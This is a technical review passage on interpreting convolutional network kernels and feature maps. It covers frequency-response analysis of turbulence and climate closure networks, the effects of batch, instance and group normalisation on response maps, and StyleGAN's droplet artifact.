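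The comparison subtracts each kernel's average weight, so it ignores the sum of the weights. It therefore gives [1, 4, 1] and [−1, 2, −1] the same shape, although the first blurs and the second removes flat brightness. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) describes most depthwise kernels as versions of just eight, with every weight x replaced by ax + b, which also makes these two kernels equivalent. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues) argues that deep depthwise kernels remain general across datasets and do not become specific to the classes.

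*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* tests whether the kernels' shapes matter to the output by replacing the learned kernels in ConvNeXt-based classifiers with idealised filters. The classifiers performed almost as well, so the details that distinguish the learned kernels from the idealised filters contribute little to accuracy. This does not show which pattern any one channel detects.

### Networks that never learn their kernels

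A kernel's familiar shape may be unnecessary as well as uninformative. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) studies learning in networks with random convolution kernels, where training adjusts how the network combines their outputs. In principle, nine random three-by-three kernels are enough to reproduce any other, because they are almost certainly linearly independent. A network that applies all nine to the same channel and adds the results with suitable weights gets exactly the output of a Sobel kernel, a blur or any other kernel of that size.

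In *Towards Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks Through Visualization and Systematic Simplification*, Linse (2025) fixed the kernels to nine textbook edge and line detectors, so training learned only how to combine them. On four sets of photographs, of aircraft, cars, birds and flowers, this version of a standard classifier was 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the usual one, with the same number of trainable weights. Edge and line kernels can therefore be a good starting point for a network that learns how to combine them.

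| Work | Kernels | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gavrikov and Keuper | Learned, 3 by 3 | Mostly classifiers, some image-to-image networks |
| Babaiee and colleagues | Learned, depthwise | Classifiers |
| *The Power of Linear Combinations* | Random | Classifiers |
| Linse | Fixed edge and line detectors | Classifiers |

The results of the controls with random and fixed kernels may not apply to segmentation or denoising, where the output must be accurate at every pixel. A test on the liver U-Net would freeze the 3-by-3 kernels at random values, train only 1-by-1 layers between them, and compare the Dice scores. A similar score would mean that the clusters in the decoder were not necessary for the segmentation.

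### Block maps that change from edges to whole cells

Response maps avoid the problem of summed slices because each map shows the result after the summing. In *Analysis of the performance of U-Net neural networks*, Françani (2019) trained U-Nets to segment microscope images of yeast cells in tiny traps. To see what one network had learned, he displayed its response maps for a single image, with zero in purple and high values in yellow.

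In the encoder's first block, the maps were brightest at the borders of cells and traps. By the third block, some maps were bright across whole cells or traps. Françani interprets this as a change from low-level to high-level features. The receptive fields widen enough to allow this, from 5 pixels at the end of the first block to 32 at the end of the third, in images 128 pixels wide.

But pooling can produce a similar change without any learning. The table starts with an edge map of a cell eight pixels wide and keeps the larger value of each pair of pixels, twice:

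| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Edge map | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| After one pooling | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| After two poolings | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The outline is now a solid block. A larger cell would still have a dark centre, so this may not explain all of Françani's maps. The obvious control is to run the same image through the network with its random starting weights. Without that control, we can see where each channel was active for one image, but we can't tell whether training produced the pattern or whether the channel responds specifically to cells.

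Some maps were entirely purple, and Françani suggests that removing such channels could save computation. A channel is useless if it is zero for every image, but one image isn't enough to show that. The training images came from different focal planes, in which cells have bright halos, dark halos or almost none. In one test, a network trained on a single plane classified 98.5% of pixels correctly on that plane but only 69.5% on another. A network trained on all the planes may therefore have channels active only for some kinds of halo. Recording each channel's highest value over the whole dataset would distinguish these from channels that are always zero.

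Françani also trained 15 networks of different sizes, which is better evidence that the original U-Net is larger than the task requires. He compared them by a weighted overlap score that counts cells more heavily than background. The network closest to the original had 31 million weights and scored 0.864, while one with 5.1 million scored 0.885. A network with only 117,000 weights and two poolings scored 0.850. Another with six times as many weights but only one pooling scored 0.770, which suggests that covering more of the image at once, or having more layers, helped more than extra channels did.

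## Turbulence models: kernels read by the scales they pass

Actor and colleagues compared small kernels with known filters, mostly by shape. Some researchers who model turbulence look at frequency responses instead. Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, could make no physical sense of their network's kernels as pictures, but could sort them by the sizes of flow structure they let through. This gives every kernel a physically meaningful label. However, many random kernels would get the same labels, so the best evidence in these studies comes from retraining part of a network and seeing what changes.

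### The missing small motions

A climate or ocean model stores the flow at grid points that are often many kilometres apart. Smaller eddies fall between the points but still affect the larger flow, because the equations multiply flow quantities. If the speed is 1 at one point and 3 at its neighbour, a coarse grid stores the average, 2. The square of that average is 4, but the average of the squares is 5. The coarse model needs a correction for this difference at every point and every time step.

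To train a network to supply this correction, researchers run a computationally intensive simulation on a fine grid, smooth the result and reduce it to the coarse grid. The network learns to predict the correction from the coarse flow, and researchers can calculate the exact correction from the fine simulation.

The target depends on how the researchers smooth the fine simulation, much as the nanoparticle network's target depended on the labelling program. *Reduced Data-Driven Turbulence Closure for Capturing Long-Term Statistics* (2024) uses a Gaussian filter because the correction for a sharp frequency cut-off depends on distant points, which small kernels handle badly. A learned kernel may therefore reflect the smoothing as well as the turbulence.

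Subel and colleagues simulated two-dimensional turbulence on grids of up to 2,048 by 2,048 points, then reduced the results to 128 by 128. Their network has 11 convolution layers with 5-by-5 kernels, a ReLU after every layer but the last, and no pooling. Each of the nine hidden layers has 64 input and 64 output channels, which gives 4,096 kernel slices per layer.

### From a 5-by-5 kernel to a frequency response

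The method treats each slice separately:

1. Surround the 25 weights with zeros until the array is as large as the flow field.
2. Take its Fourier transform, which gives one complex number for each wave that fits on the grid.
3. Plot the magnitudes of these numbers, which are the factors that make up the slice's frequency response.

The third step relies on the convolution theorem, by which convolution in space becomes multiplication in frequency. If w is the padded slice, g the input channel and a hat marks a Fourier transform, the transform of the convolution is

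ŵ(k) · ĝ(k)

The wavenumber k is the number of times the wave repeats across the field in each direction. A slice is low-pass if its largest factors lie near k = 0, high-pass if they lie at the highest wavenumbers, and band-pass if they lie in between. Band-pass slices that favour one direction are Gabor-like.

The theorem is exact only if the convolution wraps around at the edges, treating the first point as the right neighbour of the last. The simulated flows wrap around in this way. Many networks instead assume zeros beyond the edge. With a 5-by-5 kernel, this changes the result within two points of the border, which is 12% of the points in each layer on a 64-by-64 grid. *Reduced Data-Driven Turbulence Closure for Capturing Long-Term Statistics* uses a similar network with wrap-around padding, although the network it adapts used zeros. Flows between walls need a different treatment. For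 convection, *Explainable transfer learning for data-driven closure modeling of Rayleigh-Benard turbulence across parameters*, a conference abstract from the same group, combines Fourier waves with Chebyshev polynomials.

Padding the kernel gives a response with 16,384 values but adds no information, because the same 25 weights determine them all. The response is therefore smooth, and the names cover broad ranges of wavenumbers. In one dimension, a plain average of five points on a 128-point grid keeps 96% of a wave with wavenumber 4, 78% of one with wavenumber 10 and 3% of one with wavenumber 25. It separates the first wave from the third but barely from the second.

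The magnitudes also leave out position. A slice that copies its input and one that moves it two points to the left both have a factor of exactly 1 for every wave. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which applies similar measures to the kernels of robot-control networks, warns that they miss sharply localised kernels for this reason. The position information is in the phases of the complex numbers, which none of the turbulence studies below analyses.

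### What ReLU does to the scales

If a layer only convolved, a low-pass slice would always contribute a smooth map. But the layer adds 64 such contributions and a bias, and then applies ReLU. Subel and colleagues derived what ReLU does to the transform of this sum, h. Apart from a constant factor,

ĝ(k) = M̂(k) ⊛ ĥ(k), with M̂(k) = Σ_α e^(−i(k_x·x_α + k_y·y_α))

The sum runs over all grid points α where h is positive, and ⊛ stands for convolution over wavenumbers. ReLU multiplies h by a mask that is 1 where h is positive and 0 elsewhere. By the convolution theorem, multiplication in space is convolution in frequency, so each output wave combines many input waves. The mask depends on h, so the mixing changes with the input.

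A single wave, cos θ, shows the effect:

max(0, cos θ) = 0.32 + 0.50·cos θ + 0.21·cos 2θ − 0.04·cos 4θ + …

ReLU turns a sine wave into the same wave at half its amplitude, plus a constant and waves at two, four and higher even multiples of its frequency. A low-pass slice can therefore lead to a response map with fine detail, because ReLU puts a sharp corner wherever the smooth sum crosses zero.

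The reverse also happens. In the next table, the signal before ReLU has only fast alternation, which is stronger on the left.

| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Before ReLU | 3, −3, 3, −3, 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Average of each pair | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After ReLU | 3, 0, 3, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Average of each pair | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

After ReLU, the high-pass kernel's map also contains a slow variation that shows where the fast fluctuations are strong. This variation is useful for predicting the effect of small eddies. Classifying the kernel as "small scales only" would miss this contribution to the next layer.

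How much this matters depends on how often h changes sign. If h is positive everywhere, the mask is 1 everywhere and ReLU does nothing. Subel and colleagues compared spectra before and after ReLU in two layers, for three pairs of flows. The retrained weights changed the spectra substantially in all three pairs, but ReLU played a significant role in only one. A kernel's frequency response can be a fair guide to its response map, but the spectra before and after ReLU have to be compared first.

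### Four ocean regimes

*Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a simplified ocean with two levels, simulated on a square 1,000 kilometres wide. The fine grid, with points 3.9 kilometres apart, resolves the main eddies, but the coarse grid, with points 15.6 kilometres apart, does not. The network receives two velocity components for each level on a 64-by-64 grid and predicts the correction to each level's potential vorticity, a measure of rotation that also accounts for the depth of the water layer.

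The network has nine convolution layers, again with 5-by-5 kernels, 64 channels and ReLU. Darman and colleagues trained a separate copy on 40,000 samples from each of four regimes:

- **Regime 0:** eddies of roughly the same shape in every direction.
- **Regime 1:** similar but larger eddies.
- **Regimes 2 and 3:** jets, which are bands of fast flow running east–west, in different numbers.

They analysed the second layer, which has 64 by 64 slices. They clustered the magnitudes of the frequency responses with k-means, and in every regime the cluster centres looked low-pass, high-pass or Gabor-like. They concluded that the types of kernel hardly depend on whether the flow has a preferred direction.

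This is less surprising than it sounds, because convolution multiplies the waves already in the input. A field of east–west jets passed through a perfectly round kernel is still a field of east–west jets, so the kernels don't need to encode the direction of the flow. Darman and colleagues also increased the number of clusters for each network until the patterns looked similar, which made agreement more likely. Fixing the number of clusters, or measuring the distance between the sets of clusters, would have tested the similarity better.

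They also recorded the wavenumber at which each slice's response is largest. Most slices peaked at the lowest or the highest wavenumbers. Gabor-like slices were less common and had no dominant direction, even though jets have one.

The types of kernel are weak evidence of what the network learned, as is the mix of kernel shapes, which Gavrikov and Keuper found to vary little between tasks. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) argues that the structure of convolutional networks constrains them to learn Gabor-like kernels. If that is right, finding such kernels in an ocean model would be evidence about convolutional networks rather than about oceans.

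### Retraining one layer

Darman and colleagues then applied the network trained on regime 0 to the other three regimes, where it did much worse than networks trained on those regimes. Next they retrained only the second layer, which holds about 14% of the network's weights, and kept the other eight layers fixed. They used 2% or 10% of the data from the new regime (800 or 4,000 samples, measured against the original 40,000).

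The table shows the correlation between the predicted and true corrections for the lower ocean level, followed by the error in the paper's units.

| New regime | Trained on it from scratch | Regime 0 network, unchanged | Retrained, 2% | Retrained, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (larger eddies) | 0.991 / 0.22 | 0.991 / 0.73 | 0.993 / 0.19 | 0.993 / 0.19 |
| 2 (jets) | 0.923 / 0.61 | 0.634 / 1.36 | 0.891 / 0.71 | 0.895 / 0.70 |
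| 3 (jets) | 0.960 / 0.44 | 0.835 / 1.12 | 0.931 / 0.57 | 0.938 / 0.54 |

Retraining removed most of the extra error, and using 10% of the data instead of 2% reduced it only slightly more. For the upper level, the correlation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95, although the unchanged network had a higher error in every regime.

Darman and colleagues looked for the cause in the spectra of the response maps, averaged over all channels. From the early layers onwards, the unchanged network's maps had weaker spectra on the new regimes than on regime 0. Its output was also weaker than the true correction. After retraining, the spectrum rose slightly in the second layer, and the rise carried through to the output. Only the comparison at the output shows an error, because a hidden layer has no correct spectrum and two different flows should produce different spectra.

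The peaks in the slices became higher on average when they stayed at the same wavenumber. Many of the others moved to a lower wavenumber, which suggests more emphasis on large structures.

This is stronger evidence than a picture of the kernels, because the researchers changed only the second layer and measured the effect on the output against a known answer. The improvement must come from that layer's new weights and biases.

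But retraining changes more than 100,000 weights at once, so it doesn't show which changes improved the predictions. In regime 1, the improvement may have come mostly from rescaling the output. The unchanged network already had a correlation of 0.991, the same as the network trained from scratch. Correlation doesn't depend on overall amplitude, so the unchanged network predicted almost exactly the right pattern at the wrong amplitude. Multiplying its output by a single number should fix most of that error without new kernels, and higher peaks in the second layer would have much the same effect. For the jets, the unchanged network's correlation also fell, so the retrained layer must have changed the pattern as well.

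Two follow-up experiments could separate these effects. One would retrain the layer but let each slice change only in strength, with its shape fixed. The other would retrain the layer fully, then restore the old weights of the slices whose peaks had shifted and measure how much of the improvement disappears. Darman and colleagues report neither.

### Comparing an early layer with a late one

Subel and colleagues had a useful control, because they retrained different layers on the same data. They used three pairs of flows:

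| Pair | Original flow | New flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turbulence dying away | Turbulence driven by a steady force |
| 2 | Reynolds number 1,000 | Reynolds number 100,000 |
| 3 | Force with wavenumber 25 | Force with wavenumber 4 |

The Reynolds number compares a flow's tendency to keep moving with the damping effect of its viscosity, and a higher number means more small eddies. The networks learned from 2,000 widely spaced samples of the original flow, and retraining used a tenth as many from the new one. The published version, *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling*, reports retraining every hidden layer, every pair and every set of three, a total of 129 combinations.

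Retraining the second layer alone worked best for pairs 2 and 3. For pair 1, it closed most of the gap, and adding the fifth layer closed the rest. This goes against the usual advice from image classification to retrain the last layers because early ones are supposed to be general. In pair 1, the coarse simulation was as poor with a retrained tenth layer as with the original network.

Only a few of a layer's 4,096 slices changed much in retraining, so Subel and colleagues examined the four that changed most. In the second layer, nearly all of these had been almost inactive and became clear low-pass kernels. In the tenth layer, they became complicated kernels, some band-pass or high-pass. The new flows differ from the old ones partly at large scales, so the researchers concluded that the second layer works better because it can learn the low-pass kernels that the change requires.

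One of their checks traced the effect of a new low-pass kernel in the second layer to a response map in the tenth. The kernel changed the map at wavenumbers up to about 20 but not at higher ones, as its frequency response predicts. This is much better evidence than a label, because it shows that the kernel's low-pass effect persists through eight more layers. However, the check covers only one example, taken from the kernels that had changed most.

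Pair 3 doesn't fit the explanation so well. There the new force adds large structures to the flow, so low-pass kernels should be essential. Yet retraining the tenth layer, the worst choice, closed the gap when the researchers ran the coarse simulation with the network in it. The results were only slightly less accurate than those from retraining the second layer. Either the tenth layer can handle large scales another way, or those scales don't have to be very accurate in the simulation.

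The second layer may also have an advantage because retraining finds good weights there more easily, whatever type of kernel they form. Subel and colleagues shifted the weights of different layers in random directions and plotted the error on the new flow. The error stayed low and changed smoothly around the second layer's weights, but was higher and less regular for the deepest layers. The two explanations could both be true, and the experiment doesn't separate them. One way to separate them would be to add low-pass kernels to the tenth layer by hand before retraining it.

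### Winds and wakes

*Explainable Offline-Online Training of Neural Networks for Parameterizations* (Pahlavan, Hassanzadeh and Alexander, 2023) applies the same method to gravity waves, which are ripples in the atmosphere that rise, break and push on the wind. The model is a single column of air above the equator, where the wind reverses direction in a cycle of about 28 months. A 12-layer network receives the wind at 37 heights and predicts the push at each. The network has 15 channels, kernels with five weights, and tanh in place of ReLU.

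Pahlavan and colleagues sorted kernel slices by the wavenumber at which the response peaks, a whole number from 0 to 18. About 45% peaked at 0 or 18, and including the next two most common values, 5 and 13, brought the total to about 65%. They link the low-pass kernels to the influence of winds far below, and the high-pass ones to local conditions where a wave breaks. Both influences are real, but a low-pass kernel with five weights averages only five heights. The network can use distant winds because its 12 layers together reach 24 heights up and 24 down, and kernels of any type can pass that information along.

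A network trained on 100 years of data reproduced the wind cycle, while one trained on 18 consecutive months did not. The researchers then retrained only layers 2 and 11 of the second network, using time-averaged statistics of the wind instead of further examples of the correct push. This restored a realistic cycle and moved the shares of the four most common kernel types closer to those in the 100-year network.

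One would expect that pattern if the shares mattered, but each of these layers has only 225 slices. If the slices were independent and the true share were 20%, the measured share would vary between networks by nearly three percentage points by chance. Training several networks on the full 100 years would show whether the shares are stable enough to compare meaningfully.

In an earlier study, *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network System*, Lee and You (2019) took a similar approach to the wake behind a cylinder. They trained a set of networks to predict the next state of a three-dimensional flow from the previous four. For the strongest channel in the first layer, they calculated the frequency response of each 3-by-3-by-3 kernel slice along the three directions. They found low-pass, high-pass, band-pass and band-stop slices. Band-stop slices weaken a middle range of scales. Other slices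 passed all scales about equally.

Each of these slices is easier to interpret because it acts on a known quantity, such as the latest velocity along the stream. But calculating the response along one direction at a time leaves out every wave that varies in two or three directions, and those waves make up most of a turbulent flow.

Lee and You also found that many response maps in the same layer were nearly identical. They trained a version with fewer channels and 85% fewer weights, and its predictions were almost the same. The size of a channel's response was a poor guide to whether it could be removed, since the channel with the third weakest response in its layer still showed clear vortices and used all the input quantities.

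### Would untrained kernels get the same names?

In one dimension, any three-weight kernel, trained or not, fits one of the five descriptions that Lee and You use: high-pass, low-pass, band-pass, band-stop or about equal. This is because the kernel's squared frequency response is a quadratic function of cos θ, where θ runs from 0 for a constant field to π for the fastest wave. As θ increases, such a function can only rise, fall, have one hump, have one dip or stay flat.

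With five weights, the squared response is a fourth-degree polynomial in cos θ, so it can have at most three peaks, including any at the two ends. Low-pass, high-pass and band-pass again cover almost every kernel, although one with several peaks may fit more than one category.

Random kernels also peak at the ends of the frequency range surprisingly often. A kernel whose five weights all have the same sign always responds most to a constant field, because the contributions add up fully only there, and one whose signs alternate responds most to the fastest wave. More generally, the transform at either end is a single real number, while in between it has a cosine part and a sine part that are rarely both large or both small. The squared response of random kernels therefore varies more at the ends, although its average is the same for every wave, and its largest value falls there more often.

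A numerical estimate for independent weights from the same normal distribution shows how large the effect is:

| Kernels | Share that peak at the lowest or highest wavenumber |
|---|---|
| Random, three weights | About 60% |
| Random, five weights | About 40% |
| Trained, five weights (Pahlavan and colleagues) | About 45% |

The 45% share is only slightly higher than the share for random kernels. It looks like strong evidence that the network has learned low-pass and high-pass kernels only when compared with the 11% expected if peaks were spread evenly over the 19 possible wavenumbers. The common peaks at wavenumbers 5 and 13 may be a clearer sign of training, but checking this also requires a count from random kernels.

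The same argument applies to the ocean network's two-dimensional kernels, where it also helps to tell training from chance. Changing the sign of every other column of weights turns a kernel that peaks at a constant field into one that peaks at the fastest east–west wave. Random weights are equally likely before and after this change, so random kernels should peak equally often at the constant field, the fastest east–west wave, the fastest north–south wave and the one-point checkerboard. In a histogram with the constant field at the centre, the checkerboard lies in the corners and the two waves lie at the midpoints of the edges. Darman and colleagues describe high counts only at the centre and corners. If counts really are lower at the midpoints, training has probably favoured certain kernels, but the paper gives no numbers for these places.

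None of the four studies reports sorting untrained kernels in its main text. Comparing them with trained kernels is quick and can be informative, as work on image classifiers has shown. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) splits three-by-three kernels from two classifiers into nine frequency components. The strength is spread evenly over all nine before training, but afterwards most of it is in the constant component and the two simplest gradients.

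*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) shows that training can push kernels towards low frequencies, but not in every layer. When a classifier was trained on very small photographs, layers 2 to 6 became low-frequency, while layers 1, 7 and 8 did not. When it was trained on ImageNet, every layer except the first became low-frequency. Comparing the trained kernels with their starting weights can show where this shift occurred.

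Such a comparison could also show whether many of the turbulence networks' slices have stayed close to their random starting weights, as those in the liver U-Net's encoder may have.

Darman and colleagues mention two further weaknesses of sorting kernels by their peaks. Some kernels have several peaks of similar height, and recording only the highest ignores the others. A small change in the weights can then move the recorded peak from one end of the spectrum to the other, even though the kernel behaves almost as before. Some of the shifts they found after retraining could have this cause. Comparing the whole response before and after retraining, as Subel and colleagues did for the slices that changed most, avoids the problem.

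The other weakness is the loss of direction. To measure whether peaks moved towards larger structures, they combined the two wavenumbers into one:

κ = √(k_x² + k_y²)

κ stays the same when a kernel switches from passing east–west waves to passing north–south waves of the same length. That switch may be one of the most important changes for a network that has to adapt from round eddies to jets.

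## How normalisation, bias and ReLU change what a kernel and its map show

On its own, the kernel [−1, 0, 1] responds to every rise and fall in brightness, however small. In most networks, a normalisation layer and ReLU process this response before it reaches the next layer. The result can be a detector of strong rises, a detector of strong falls, or a channel that is zero almost everywhere, depending on a few learned numbers that a picture of the kernel doesn't show.

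### Folding batch normalisation into the kernel

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that makes training much faster. During training, the network processes images in small batches. For each channel, the layer calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the raw responses r, over all positions in all images of the batch. It then outputs

y = γ·(r − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

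Here γ is a learned scale and β a learned shift, one of each per channel, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After training, the layer uses fixed averages of μ and σ², so it does the same multiplication and addition at every position of every image. We can therefore merge it with the convolution before it. If the convolution has weights w and bias b, the merged layer has

w_eff = γ·w / √(σ² + ε)

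b_eff = β + γ·(b − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

*An Overview of Arithmetic Adaptations for Inference of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) derives these formulas to save computing time. They also help with interpretation because they give the kernel that the network effectively applies.

Suppose the raw responses of the kernel [−1, 0, 1] have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learned scale and shift are 0.2 and −0.5. If we ignore ε, folding the normalisation into the kernel multiplies every weight by 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, which gives [−2, 0, 2] with a bias of −0.5.

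| Input | Raw response | After normalisation | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Rise of 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Rise of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rise of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fall of 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.7 | 0 |

The output 2r − 0.5 is positive only when r is above 0.25, so weaker rises and all falls disappear from the map. Above that threshold, the map exaggerates differences. One rise in the table is twice as high as another but produces seven times the response.

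With a scale of −0.2, the folded kernel is [2, 0, −2], and the channel responds only to falls of more than 0.25. Anyone who inferred the edge direction from the original weights would get it backwards. With a scale of 0.2 and a shift of +0.5, flat areas have a value of 0.5, and the map is bright nearly everywhere but dark at steep falls.

The size of the original weights doesn't affect the folded kernel. If training had produced [−10, 0, 10], the raw responses and their standard deviation would also be ten times larger, and folding would again give [−2, 0, 2]. Multiplying the weights by any positive number leaves the layer's output unchanged. Ioffe and Szegedy write that this holds for any number, but a negative one reverses the sign of r − μ without changing σ.

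A kernel that looks almost blank may therefore be as active as its neighbours. The dead kernels in SRCNN were different because the network had no normalisation layer to amplify them. With normalisation, only a channel whose variance is as small as ε stays weak. Folding the normalisation into the weights multiplies all slices of one output channel by the same factor, so it doesn't change their shapes. But it can change which channels look strong, and so change any count of near-zero slices, such as Gavrikov and Keuper's.

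The convolution's own bias is just as uninformative, because a constant added to every raw response raises the mean by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes it. The useful value is the effective bias, which sets the threshold together with ReLU.

Before plotting kernels, one should put each output channel's stored mean and variance and its learned scale and shift into the two formulas, and print the effective bias beside each plot. This works if the normalisation layer directly follows the convolution and nothing else uses the convolution's output. *To Fold or Not to Fold* (2022) covers networks in which a second branch takes the output before normalisation. Folding would change that branch's input, so the paper's method also adjusts the branch's weights to undo the change.

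If ReLU comes between the convolution and the normalisation layer, those two layers cannot merge. The normalisation's scale and shift can instead merge into the next convolution, where each channel's scale multiplies the kernel slices that read that channel and the shift becomes part of the bias. This is exact except near the border of an image padded with zeros, because the padding does not receive the shift.

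### Why the same network can give two different maps

The folded kernel describes the network only in inference mode, when normalisation uses stored averages. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) uses a moving average of the variance in its folding formula. In training mode, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch, so an image's response map depends on the other images in the batch. Maps saved in training mode can therefore differ from those the network computes in normal use.

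The difference can be large when batches are small. In *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* (2025), Buglakova, Archit and colleagues trained three-dimensional U-Nets on microscope volumes too big to process at once. They cut the volumes into tiles and trained on one tile at a time. On an electron microscope volume of organoids, which are small lab-grown clusters of tissue, they then ran the same weights on the same validation images in both modes:

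| Structure | Dice, inference mode | Dice, training mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inside of cells | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Cell boundaries | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Material between cells | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Neither mode was better for everything. When the researchers also rescaled the brightness of each tile separately, the Dice score between the two modes' predictions was only 0.16. A conclusion about which channels detect cell boundaries could easily depend on the mode. It is safest to save maps in the mode that produced the results being explained.

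### When every image sets its own scale

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016), in *Instance Normalization*, changed the batch normalisation layer to calculate μ and σ separately for each image and channel, during both training and inference. Their network redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, and they wanted it to discard the photograph's contrast because the contrast of the result should come from the painting. Replacing batch normalisation with the new layer greatly improved the pictures.

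The edge kernel shows what this does to a response map. Take a row of pixels with 100 raw responses. One step of height h produces a response of h at two positions and zero at the other 98. Then

μ = 2h / 100 = 0.02h

σ = √(2h² / 100 − μ²) = 0.14h

and the normalised response at the edge is (h − 0.02h) / 0.14h = 7.0. The height h cancels, so a barely visible step and a very strong one produce the same map, as long as σ² is much larger than ε.

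Adding a second step of height 10h far away in the same row raises the mean to 0.22h and the standard deviation to about 1.40h.

| Row | First edge | Second edge | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edge | 7.0 | – | −0.14 |
| Both edges | 0.56 | 6.97 | −0.16 |

The response at the first edge falls from 7.0 to 0.56, although nothing near it has changed. A learned scale of 1 and a shift of −0.6 would make it negative, and ReLU would then set it to zero.

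After instance normalisation, a response map measures how far each response stands out from the rest of the same channel in the same image, so it can't be used to compare edge strength between images. Normalisation preserves the order of the responses within a map and the position of the peak. But an image with no edges also produces peaks, because the layer amplifies faint noise until its standard deviation is 1.

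The display code in *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* has the same effect on its panels, but a common colour scale fixes this. Instance normalisation, however, is part of the network, so later layers receive only the rescaled values. Saving the map just before the normalisation layer recovers the raw responses, though earlier instance normalisation layers may already have removed the contrast. The layer's effect also can't be folded into a fixed kernel, because the factor γ/σ changes with every image.

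Researchers sometimes normalise features after saving them, which removes their strength. *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (2026), a paper on editing images by altering a network's features, reports that this step substantially changed the results for every mapping method tested. The features from the last stages of two networks were left unnormalised because normalising them strongly affected the reconstructed images, but earlier stages of one of these networks needed normalisation for stable training. Researchers who report results from saved features should therefore state whether the features were normalised.

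### Influence from outside the receptive field

The second edge in the example could be any distance away, so the receptive field formula no longer gives an upper limit. Buglakova and colleagues confirmed that in their U-Net with instance normalisation, every pixel of a tile could influence the output at the tile's centre. But the region with a strong influence stayed the same, because the convolutions determine it.

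They then measured the consequences by predicting the same pixels from two overlapping tiles. They compared only pixels far enough from the tile borders for the convolutions to have their full context, so a network without this long-range influence would give identical predictions. With stored averages and the same input rescaling for the whole volume, the predictions were identical. With instance normalisation, the mismatch for boundaries (one minus the Dice score) was 0.05 to 0.20 across the three datasets. Some stitched predictions also contained false structures in nearly empty areas, as one might expect from a layer that amplifies whatever signal is present.

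The paper's remedy, batch renormalisation, starts training with batch statistics and gradually switches to the stored averages. This removed the mismatch between training and inference and gave Dice scores of 0.73 for the organoids' cell boundaries and 0.85 for the material between cells. Because the averages are fixed at inference, one can also fold this layer into the kernels.

A network can even learn to send information through the normalisation statistics. Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Spooky Action at a Distance*, trained a one-dimensional network to output each position's place in a sequence of 600 random numbers. The only clues to position are the zeros that pad the two ends, and the convolutions can carry this information just 64 positions inwards from each end. Without normalisation, the network's average output was about zero throughout the middle. Instance normalisation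 made it rise steadily along the whole sequence, although individual predictions varied.

Pfrommer and colleagues think positions with overlapping receptive fields can recognise each other's noise and pass signals by changing the shared mean and standard deviation. They tested this with two sequences connected only through a normalisation layer. The network learned to tell the sequences apart once they shared about half their values, but a constant input allowed no communication. The test shows that such communication is possible, though random noise makes it unusually easy because every stretch is distinctive.

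The result matters for denoising U-Nets, which also receive noisy inputs. Pfrommer and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a U-Net that plans robot movements. Its designers had relied on its limited receptive field to combine parts of different movements. The network uses group normalisation, which calculates one mean and one standard deviation over all positions of several channels in an image (*Group Normalization*, 2018).

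| Layer | Mean and standard deviation taken over | Fixed at inference? | Folds into a kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | One channel, all images in the batch | Yes | Yes |
| Instance normalisation | One channel, one image | No | No |
| Group normalisation | Several channels, one image | No | No |

Channels that share these numbers depend on one another. Suppose two channels with 100 positions each form a group. Channel A has the single edge of height h, and channel B is zero everywhere. The edge in A is 9.95 after normalisation. If B instead has two responses of height 10h, the edge in A drops to 0.89, even though A's kernel and input are unchanged.

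This can make an ablation misleading. Setting channel B to zero before the normalisation layer would make A's edge about eleven times stronger, so any change in the output might come from A rather than from the loss of B. Setting B to zero after the layer avoids this. Unlike instance normalisation, group normalisation preserves the relative strength of channels within a group.

### Droplets in StyleGAN

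The clearest documented case of normalisation producing a misleading pattern comes from StyleGAN, a network that generates photorealistic faces and other images. It starts from a list of random numbers, called a code, so it is not an image-to-image network, but it does build its pictures with convolutions. Each layer applies instance normalisation, then a scale and shift calculated from the code.

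Most StyleGAN images contain a blob that looks like a drop of water. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) found the blob in the response maps even where it was hard to see in the picture. It first appeared in maps of about 64 by 64 pixels, was present in every channel from there on, and grew stronger at higher resolutions. Someone looking at a single channel could easily have mistaken it for a response to a facial feature.

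Karras and colleagues suggested that the droplet lets the generator get around instance normalisation, which removes information about how strong one channel is relative to another. A very strong spike in a small area raises the channel's standard deviation, so normalisation weakens the rest of the map, just as the step of height 10h weakened the first edge. The generator can therefore set the strength of the rest of the channel by adjusting the spike.

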